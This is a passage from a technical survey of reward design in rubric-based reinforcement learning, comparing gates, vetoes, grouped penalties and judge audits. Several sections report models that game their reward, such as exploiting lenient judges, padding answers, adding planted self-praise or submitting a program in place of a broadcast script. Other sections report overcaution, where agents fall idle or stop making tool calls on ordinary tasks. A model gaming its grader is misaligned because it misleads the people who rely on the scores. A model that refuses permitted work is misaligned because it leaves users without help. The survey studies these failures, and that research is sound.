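Adding the first multiplier is the closest these systems come to a direct test of a separate penalty, because nothing else in the reward changed. It cut flagged answers by about a third, and the agent answered more requests instead of avoiding them. Part of the drop in flagged answers was expected, because the judge counts the same broken rules that the multiplier penalizes. The share of customers whose need the agent addressed hardly changed.

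Replacing the overall compliance score with weighted checks improved all three measures. However, the new penalty also covered failure to address the customer's need, which probably explains much of the ten-point rise in that measure. Stoianov and colleagues did not compare their weights with equal ones, so the result provides little evidence about whether 0.1 to 0.5 was a good range.

They then deployed the agent. In a randomized test with about 17,500 conversations in each arm, it closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's existing bot. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 sampled conversation segments. The new agent also had a better knowledge base and different tools, so the test measures the whole system. In an earlier trial, the version trained with this reward made critical errors in 0.9% of reviewed conversations, compared with 3.1%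 for a version of the same model that had only imitated a stronger model's answers.

### A gate on essential requirements

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a much harsher rule to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. Its reward is

$$R = m_{\text{content}}\; m_{\text{format}} \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

where $w_k$ is a weight from 1 to 3 and $\tilde s_k$ is the response's rescaled score on requirement $k$. Both masks $m$ are either 0 or 1. The content mask is the gate described earlier, which removes the whole reward if the response fails one essential requirement or only partly meets two. The format mask does the same for responses that get stuck repeating themselves or mix languages.

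Suppose a question asks in which year a chart peaks. The rubric has one essential requirement, giving the right year (weight 3), and two additional ones, reading the axis correctly (weight 2) and naming the unit (weight 1). A response that gives the right year and reads the axis correctly but leaves out the unit earns 5 out of 6. If a response gives the wrong year but meets both additional requirements, the gate lowers its score from 3 to 0.

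The rescaling addresses a different problem. For tasks such as copying text from an image, code scores the response by its similarity to the correct text, and a copy with ten mistakes can score above 0.9, almost the same as a copy with one. The method therefore stretches the scores within each group of responses. They spread between 0.5 and 1 if every response is above a threshold, between 0 and 0.5 if none is, and between 0 and 1 if the group is mixed. If all responses tie above the threshold, they all get full credit.

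This rescaling could change which responses pass the gate. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, which is also the gate's pass mark, and a rubric has two essential requirements, each asking for a label to be copied. Every response in the group scores at least 0.95 on both. After rescaling, only the best copy of each label keeps a score of 1, and the gate treats the requirement as only partly met in every other response. A response that scored 0.98 on both labels but came second on each therefore gets nothing.

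In a group where every response fails, rescaling can do the opposite and lift the best one to the pass mark. If the similarity scores run from 0.1 to 0.3, the best becomes exactly 0.5, which counts as partly met and gets through the gate if the response has no other shortfall. This may be useful, because the model can then learn from a group in which a plain gate would have set every reward to zero.

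### Checking answers with code

With a gate, a single mistake by the judge can greatly change the reward, so much of the system is designed to reduce such mistakes. About 61% of the requirements in the judge's training data have a definite target, such as a number, a time or a position in the image. For these, a language model only copies the relevant value out of the response, and code compares it with the target. The model isn't shown the target, since it might copy that instead, or the image, since it might work out the answer itself and attribute it to the response. The same model judges the remaining requirements, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1.

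The developers also trained this judge, raising its accuracy on single requirements from 71.7% to 95.0%, measured against the combined verdicts of several stronger models. It judged every requirement correctly in only 87.3% of responses, even though the rubrics averaged three requirements.

The judge was tested on 1,000 responses that other models had deliberately made faulty, 250 of each of four kinds, to see how easily a bad response could earn credit. The table gives the percentage of undeserved credit.

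| | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code compares the values | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Code compares, but the model can see the target | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| The judge decides everything | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

One question asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response discussed combustion at length and referred to "the main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler. The judge gave it full credit. With the code check, the model found no answer to copy, and the response got zero.

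On ordinary responses, the judge was right 95.0% of the time with the code check and 95.3% without it, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the benefit. The improvement is modest, and undeserved credit for responses without a final answer is still above 11%.

The whole system did slightly better than training on final answers alone, by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. The model averaged 73.5 before training. With three different training sets, answer-only rewards raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while the rubric system reached 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, chosen on those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The comparison changes the requirements, the rescaling and the gate together, and the developers didn't train a version without the gate, so it's unknown whether the gate increased or reduced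 the gain.

The choice of training questions probably made the gate more effective. The developers kept only questions where the untrained model got no credit for an essential requirement in at least one of eight attempts. Without this filter, many groups would have contained no essential failure for the gate to act on.

### A veto for particular mistakes

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, apply the strict rule to a different kind of requirement. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,248 questions about images, with rubrics that a larger model wrote. Requirements labeled essential, important or optional have weights from 1 to 5. A fourth label, "pitfall", marks a mistake to avoid, such as claiming that an object is in the picture when it isn't. The reward is

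$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge confirms a pitfall} \\ 0.5\,a + 0.5\,\dfrac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct final answer and the sums cover only the positive requirements. A format reward is added separately.

Under a rubric with one essential requirement (weight 5), one important one (3) and one optional one (1), a response that has the correct answer but violates only the essential requirement still earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.72. A response that has the correct answer and meets all three requirements but falls into a pitfall earns 0. The instructions for writing the rubrics define an essential requirement as one whose violation makes the response "functionally useless", yet a response can make up for that violation with a correct answer and the other requirements. Pitfalls reduce the reward far more than violating an essential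 requirement does, although their weights in the rubric are only −1 or −2.

The veto also depends on a judge that receives only the response and the text of the requirement, not the image, so any mistake in the rubric directly affects the reward. If a call to the judge fails for technical reasons, the system doesn't apply the veto, so the failure at least can't reduce a good response's reward to zero.

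On four measures of general and academic knowledge, the model averaged 64.93 before reinforcement learning, 66.25 after training on final answers alone, and 67.74 after training with the formula above. A more elaborate version reached 68.04. It normalizes each requirement separately within the group and credits only the part of the response up to the sentence the judge cited. On seven tests of mathematics, charts and logic, the elaborate version scored 62.45, compared with 61.94 for final answers alone. Both rubric versions used the veto, so these gains don't isolate its effect. Batch size may also explain part of the gap, since the answer-only run processed 480 questions at a time and the main rubric run processed 192.

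### Charging only for the worst fault

A gate or a veto ignores every violation after the first, while separate penalties can charge for one oversight several times. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, chose a compromise. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview simulated patients, reach a diagnosis and suggest what should happen next. A judge scores the whole interview and can raise eight flags, divided into two groups of four. The reward is

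$$R = \text{clip}_{[-6,\,3]}\left(3\,R_{\text{clinical}} - \max_i F_i - \max_j G_j - E\right)$$

where $R_{\text{clinical}}$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, $F_i$ and $G_j$ are the penalties for the flags in the two groups, and $E$ covers technical errors and very long interviews. Only the largest penalty in each group counts.

An interview with a clinical score of 0.8 and no flags earns 2.4. Suppose that in another interview with the same score, the patient mentions a stockpile of pills, and the model neither asks about it nor treats the case as urgent. The penalty is 2.0 for missing the warning sign and 1.5 for underestimating the urgency. Both penalties belong to the same group, so only the 2.0 penalty applies, and the interview earns 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4. If both had been subtracted, it would have earned −1.1 for what was arguably one mistake.

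The drawback is that once the model has missed the warning sign, getting the urgency wrong adds no further penalty, so urgency can affect the reward only through the clinical score. The grouping also doesn't remove all double counting. Settling on a diagnosis too early carries a penalty of 2.0 in one group, and skipping a critical question carries a penalty of 1.5 in the other, so a single interview that ends too soon could incur both.

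Recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient subtracts 3.0 from the reward, as much as a perfect clinical score adds, so the total for such an interview can never be above zero. This works much like a gate, except that the reward can fall below zero, so bad interviews don't all receive the same reward. A high clinical score can still offset smaller penalties. An interview with a clinical score of 0.9 and a 1.5-point penalty receives 1.2, slightly more than the 1.05 for an interview with a clinical score of 0.35 and no penalty.

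Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in conversations with the model before and after training, and 15 others graded the transcripts without knowing which version of the model each came from. The trained model got the higher rating in 46 of 60 matched pairs. For five of the flags, the next table shows the percentage of simulated interviews in which the judge raised each one.

| Flag | Penalty | Before training | After training |
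|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an unsafe treatment | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Makes up facts | 2.0 | 46.5 | 3.1 |
| Misses a warning sign of acute harm | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Underestimates the urgency | 1.5 | 30.5 | 12.9 |
| Skips a critical question | 1.5 | 96.9 | 60.6 |

Errors in which the model did something it shouldn't have became 87% and 93% rarer, while omissions became only 37% to 58% rarer. The size of the penalty can't fully explain this difference, since making up facts and missing a warning sign both carry a penalty of 2.0. Omissions may be harder to fix because the model has to discover which question it should have asked. The rates aren't perfectly comparable, though, because those for invented facts and skipped questions come from 127 ordinary cases, while the other three come from 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behavior. The flag for skipped questions is also very strict,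 since missing one item on a long list triggers it.

The reported results compare the trained model only with the same model before training, so they don't show what the penalties contributed beyond the clinical score. The judge is also from the same model family as the model that provided the training reward. When Schmidgall and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna grade the ordinary cases instead, the improvement in the overall reward shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

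### When doing nothing is the safest choice

A model can avoid every penalty for a bad action by not acting. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls this the inaction trap and attributes it to the way GRPO compares responses. The paper focuses on agents that make phone calls and handle support requests for people, where the right result isn't enough if the agent called outside business hours or skipped a security check.

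Suppose we score four attempts at a task, giving each attempt 1 for success and subtracting 0.1 for each forbidden action, and then normalize the rewards in the usual way. One of the attempts does nothing.

| Forbidden actions | Advantage if all four attempts fail | Advantage if the attempt with one forbidden action succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (does nothing) | +1.34 | −0.21 |
| 1 | +0.45 | +1.69 |
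| 2 | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| 3 | −1.34 | −0.84 |

When every attempt fails, only the penalty separates their scores, so the idle attempt scores highest. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because its size cancels when the advantages are computed. A single success makes the idle attempt's advantage negative. The risk of rewarding idleness is therefore greatest early in training and on hard tasks, where successes are rare.

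When Li and Shi trained agents with a penalty for breaking rules and no reward for success, the success rate fell to zero in every run. Their recommended method keeps the reward for success as the main signal, penalizes the specific action that broke the rule, and gives credit for the required step. It normalizes the two signals separately. It also adds a few scripted examples of correct behavior for the model to imitate at the start, and phases out the penalties and credits once the model reliably follows the rules. Agents trained with the penalty but without the credit and the examples did not reliably both succeed and follow the rules.

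On TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer, the full method reduced destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, averaged over five runs. The agents issued about 13 useful commands per attempt, compared with 4 under the success-only reward, so they weren't idle. But the 4-billion-parameter model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with either reward, so this test can't show whether the penalty would hurt a capable agent's performance. Simpler administration and customer-service tasks provide better evidence, since the agents kept a high success rate there and broke almost no rules.

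They also recommend penalizing bad actions but never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. This advice doesn't carry over directly to rubrics for written answers. An empty reply to the parent of the feverish baby violates the essential requirement to send them to a doctor, so penalizing that omission can't encourage silence. An empty reply avoids only the penalties for saying something wrong. In the psychiatric study, where several flags penalized missing questions, training made the model ask far more questions. The median length of its interviews with psychiatrists playing the patients rose from 8 turns to 60.

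The veto in *V-Rubrics* is more likely to encourage short answers. In the example above, a response that meets everything except the optional requirement gets a reward of 0.94. Adding a sentence to meet that requirement would raise the reward to 1, but if the sentence falls into a pitfall, the reward drops to 0. Adding it therefore increases the expected reward only if the chance of a pitfall is below 5.6%. When the risk is higher, training favors leaving the sentence out, which may be right if the detail is invented but could also remove useful information.

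Stoianov and colleagues saw a similar result when they rewarded their support agent for accuracy alone. The judge flagged 24.8% of its answers, compared with 76.7% when they rewarded only coverage of the operator's verified statements. But the agent rewarded for accuracy addressed the customer's need in 61.8% of cases, compared with 86.8% for the agent rewarded for coverage. It had an incentive to reply briefly, leave parts of the question unanswered or pass the customer to a human. Later versions rewarded the agent more for covering more of the operator's content. They gave no reward for handing over the conversation unless the customer seemed to ask for a human or the request apparently needed no lookup.

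### Skipped reasoning and unfinished runs

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use software tools safely. Its reward averages scores between −1 and 1 in four categories: the choice of tools, the information passed to them, the safety of the final response and its helpfulness. Violating a strict requirement gives the whole category a penalty score. The method also subtracts 0.6 when the model writes no reasoning before the final response, because a model might drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety requirements. A run that hits the length limit before finishing gets a fixed −0.5.

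With equal weights for the four categories, a run that meets every requirement earns 1. A run that violates only a strict requirement about tools, with a penalty score of −1, earns (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. An otherwise flawless run with no reasoning earns 0.4, so under these assumptions a run that breaks a strict safety rule scores higher than a safe run that gives no reasoning. The actual weights vary with the type of task, which may prevent this. The fixed penalty for unfinished runs has a similar weakness. A finished run that violates every requirement earns −1, so an agent that is doing very badly scores higher by not finishing.

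Most of the training tasks also favored caution, since 2,000 of the 2,353 involved a harmful request. The table compares the results for two models, in percent. Risk is the average over four safety benchmarks, and the last column is tool-call accuracy on ordinary tasks.

| Model and training | Risk | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple rule | 24.2 | 80.8 |
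| Qwen3-8B, RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, simple rule | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DPO | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |

For harmful requests, the simple rule gives full reward to an agent that refuses and calls no tools. GLM-4.7-Flash trained with this rule ended up repeating text or making no tool calls even on ordinary tasks, as it did in two further runs, but Qwen3-8B did not have this problem. With the RUBAS reward, GLM-4.7-Flash kept its ability to use tools. The comparison tests the whole reward, so it does not isolate the effect of the strict requirements or the penalty for missing reasoning.

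A good reward did not by itself prevent training from failing. Loye and colleagues chose the DPO training pairs with the same RUBAS scores, but GLM-4.7-Flash stopped making correct tool calls. Its risk score of 6.9% was the lowest in the table, so a developer who measured only violations would have picked this model even though it could no longer complete its tasks.

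## Audits of models as rubric training continues

A rising training reward is weak evidence that a model is improving, because it comes from the same judge the model is trained to satisfy. Several studies from 2026 therefore save copies of a model during training and have other judges score them.

### Credit that other judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run uses a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checks the model's responses to 300 test prompts against the same kind of rubric, but its verdicts don't affect training.

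The study's main measure is the exploitation rate, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E = \frac{\sum_j w_j n_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the training judge credits requirement $j$ now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $u_j$ is 1 if all three panel members say the response violates it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted requirements and all three panel members say the response violates four of them, the rate is 40%.

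With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The rate also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medicine with the weak judge.

Some of the rise may occur because, late in training, the model already has credit for most requirements it can easily meet. New credit increasingly comes from harder ones, where a verdict of "met" is more likely to be wrong. But the panel's own scores also fell. In medicine with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The same model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

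The next table shows how often five candidate judges disagreed with the panel's majority on the untrained model's responses. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: missed violations | Medicine: false alarms | Science: missed violations | Science: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
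| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

These numbers understate how common false alarms are. The untrained model met only about 29% of the medical requirements, so false alarms on 3.2% of all verdicts mean the strong judge wrongly failed roughly 11% of the requirements that responses met. If its errors were independent, a score ceiling triggered by failing any of five essential requirements would wrongly cap about 44% of flawless responses.

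The panel makes mistakes too. Its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for accuracy (macro-F1) against human experts' labels. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Because the panel's members are about as accurate as the strong judge, some of the credit that the panel rejected in that judge's runs may have been deserved.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

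The study sorted all 53,447 cases of wrongly credited requirements by the reason for the judge's error. A model from the panel explained each case, and a smaller model classified the explanations.

- In 36.0% of cases, the requirement had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something the response only implied, or never stated, as if it were explicit. This resembles the vacuous credit that Fan and Yoon measured.
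- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

In the fever example, a judge might wrongly credit a response that mentions a doctor but not the urgency, or one that recommends calling a pharmacist. No ceiling would then apply to that response.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Splitting requirements into single claims should help with the first kind, as long as the designer also splits the weight among those claims.

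### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Checking every requirement with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten responses to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the model finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

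where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The signal is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model's ordinary behavior is becoming more like its behavior when it can see the rubric.

The signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 across the four runs. With the weak judge, the signal and the panel's score both peaked in mid-training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score at any of the three model sizes. Stopping at the training reward's peak would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

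But the signal only measures whether the model is learning to follow the rubric. If the rubric leaves something out, the signal can keep improving while the responses get worse. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have had no reason to stop early.

### Judges with and without the rubric

The panel then compared the untrained model with the final medical model, which was trained with the strong judge, on 500 prompts. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The next table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

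| Quality | Medical test prompts: before | After | HealthBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness clearly rose, while conciseness, relevance and factual correctness fell. Quality fell much less on HealthBench, where responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 3,400, than on the medical test prompts, where they grew to almost 5,800. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the overall decline from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

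The instructions for judging without a rubric probably made long answers look worse. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer response with the same share of false claims would get a lower rating. Responses that met more of the requirements that ask for content tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. No doctors compared the two models' answers.

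### Missing requirements or additive scoring

According to the study, this happens because the rubrics list what a response should contain but rarely what it should avoid. Requirements to include something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight, while requirements to be correct or to leave something out made up only 8.6%. During training, responses met more of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%).

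*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes this mainly to additive aggregation. The numbers above fit that explanation too, since the added content raised the score by about 13.4 points and the new violations lowered it by less than 0.2.

Higher weights on the existing requirements wouldn't be enough to reverse the result. Requirements about errors and unwanted content would need about 88% of the weight for the two changes to cancel out. The rubrics barely captured a decline that was obvious to judges working without them, which suggests that important requirements were missing. But these figures are averages over many prompts, and different weights would also have changed what the model learned.

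The researchers could test this further without training another model by checking, on each prompt where the two kinds of judging disagree, whether the trained model's response meets every requirement that the untrained model's response meets. If it does, no formula that gives credit for meeting requirements could rank the trained response lower, so the rubric must be missing something. If it violates a requirement that the untrained model's response meets, a ceiling or a larger penalty might reverse the ranking. The study doesn't report how often each case occurs.

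A stronger test would train four models with the same judge, two on the original rubrics and two on rubrics with added requirements about errors and padding. In each pair, one model's reward would be a weighted sum, and the other's would combine the same kind of separate verdicts with a non-additive formula. The rubrics caused the problem if the added requirements fix it even with a weighted sum, while the sum caused it if the non-additive formula fixes it with the original rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the requirements recovered about as much of the loss as adding one general requirement, so both explanations may be partly right.

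### Judges with a planted bias

It is usually hard to know which of a judge's biases a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding the bias themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a certain layout.

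The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. On instruction-following tasks, for example, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Six runs is a small sample, but the result may help explain why models so often learn to write long answers, since longer answers tend to meet more requirements.

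The bias also made the models worse at the task. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model didn't exploit the bonus in the other two runs because the rewarded behavior was too rare in those tasks for it to discover in time. A judge's flaw that is harmless in a short training run can therefore cause trouble in a longer one.

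### Leaving out requirements at random

*Rubric Dropout* scores each group of responses on a random part of its rubric to make such flaws harder to exploit. GPT-4o-mini is the judge during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grades responses to other prompts.

Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 31.2 on the hard part of HealthBench near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses kept rising. On ResearchQA, the model's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The next table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, over steps 400–600.

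| Requirements dropped | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 20% | 28.7 | not tested |
| 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 40% | 28.5 | not tested |
| 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 60% | 27.7 | not tested |

The study recommends dropping 30–50% of the requirements. The gain on ResearchQA is large, but the medical differences could easily be due to chance. Almost every setting had only one run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model with half the medical requirements dropped, which averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. With no requirements dropped, the model averaged 23.2.

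Dropout mainly slows the decline. The medical score peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the requirements dropped, so a developer who could recognize the peak would do about as well without dropout by stopping training there. Even with dropout, the ResearchQA score fell more than 16 points from its peak.

The study also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to requirements on which responses differ. POW3R averaged 27.0 on the medical test, slightly worse than ordinary training. The study's version left out the original's steps for balancing categories and changing weights gradually, so the result is weak evidence against the published method.

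### When the dropped requirement is essential

Dropping requirements at random isn't safe when one of them is essential. In the fever example, response A is the long guide that never sends the parent to a doctor. Response B sends the parent to a doctor but half-violates three minor requirements. With the full rubric and graded severity, B scores 0.91 and A scores 0.69. If the essential requirement is dropped, A has no faults and beats B unless all three of the minor requirements B half-violates are dropped too.

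In a group of only these two responses, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring one −1, however much their scores differ. The next table shows the average effect.

| Requirements dropped | B wins | A wins | Average advantage for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| 2 of 8 | 75% | 25% | +0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 48.6% | +0.01 |

Dropping half the requirements leaves almost no incentive to send the baby to a doctor. The paper proves that dropout preserves the relative sizes of the advantages on average, but this holds only before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation. After that division, A's small lead in one step counts as much as B's large lead in another.

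Dropping similar requirements together, which the paper calls block dropout, raised the stronger judge's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But it could make this problem worse. If two requirements both penalize failing to send the baby to a doctor, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear 25% of the time when they are dropped independently and 50% of the time when they are in the same block.

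The simplest solution is never to drop essential requirements, a variant the paper mentions but didn't test. Because its judge already checks the full rubric in a single call, a ceiling could also use the verdict on an essential requirement that the sum leaves out. Either way, the model would again have a fixed target, so the judge would need to be especially reliable on that requirement.

### Adding penalties for new faults

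Another approach is to change the rules when the model finds a way around them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a preference reward model instead of a rubric score. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores and can add one penalty for a fault that seems to earn a high reward. A judge then checks every response for the faults on the list, and each one it finds subtracts 0.5:

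$$r = r_{\text{preference}} - 0.5\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of faults. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

In mental-health counseling, the method found 20 faults, including asking several questions at once, opening with filler, lecturing unprompted and telling patients what they had realized before the patients said it. When the model was trained without penalties, about 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay". In creative writing, the method found 15 faults, including repetitive plots, sentimental epilogues, garbled text and heroes with increasingly cosmic powers. Almost every story from the model trained without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

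| | Counseling, scored 1 to 6: best | Late in training | Writing, scored 0 to 100: best | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Unlike dropout on the medical test, the penalties also clearly raised the best score. The same model proposed the penalties and graded the benchmarks, but the gains in counseling were similar or larger with two other judges. After Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the counseling faults, the policy exploited it in mostly different ways.

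All the penalties are the same size, so a filler opening is penalized as much as attributing to a patient something they didn't say. Five of the 20 counseling penalties concern unrequested explanations of a symptom or technique, despite a step meant to remove duplicates, so one short lecture could trigger several if they were active together. None of the 20 concerns a missed sign of danger, perhaps because the method looks for habits in high-scoring replies, and omissions are harder to notice.

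### Rewriting the rubric during training

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubric itself. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses the rubric to write a good reference answer to each prompt. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring response with this answer. If the response met a requirement through a trick, the judge rewrites the requirement or adds a constraint against the trick. Any later response that violates the constraint gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality into a new or stricter requirement.

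In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script". The model wrote a Python program and got the credit. The judge then added a constraint that the script be for a broadcast.

CARE also comes closest to comparing a gate with a weighted average in training. For this test, Li and colleagues used only the part of CARE that repairs requirements after a trick. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter base model.

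| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Added constraints, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Added constraints, with a gate | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

The gate did better on all three tests, but the comparison is slightly imperfect because each run had its own constraints, written in response to its own model's tricks. The gate also applied only to those constraints, so the result doesn't show whether a gate on the original essential requirements would help.

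A mistaken constraint does a lot of harm when it acts as a gate, and the reference answers greatly reduced such mistakes. Two frontier models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about tricks when the judge had a reference answer, but with 65.3% when it didn't. Without the reference answers, the model scored 77.4 on InfoBench, lower than with a fixed rubric.

The full method's responses beat the reference answers 24% of the time at step 100 and 45% at step 300, and three training runs gave nearly identical results. Training with a fixed rubric peaked around step 100 and then declined. CARE made each step take 41% longer, not counting the time to write and check the reference answers.

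### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes in rubrics before training starts. One model tries to write a bad response that meets every requirement. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer approves the changes. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, a response correctly named Paris as the capital of France but put it in Asia, and the original rubric checked only the name.

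Accuracy at picking the better of two responses, averaged over nine test sets, was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, 74.0% with the best competing method and 70.1% with rubrics written in one attempt. It dropped to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing the bad responses.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 prompts. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the lead over the strongest alternative was often less than one point. The gains held when the benchmarks corrected for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Yang and colleagues didn't track the models through training to see whether performance later declined.

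The repaired rubrics still weight every requirement equally and add up the results. A repair only needs to make the bad response fail one requirement, so on a list of five, that response can still score 0.80. It would then beat an honest answer that missed two minor points, even if the requirement the bad response failed was the most important one.
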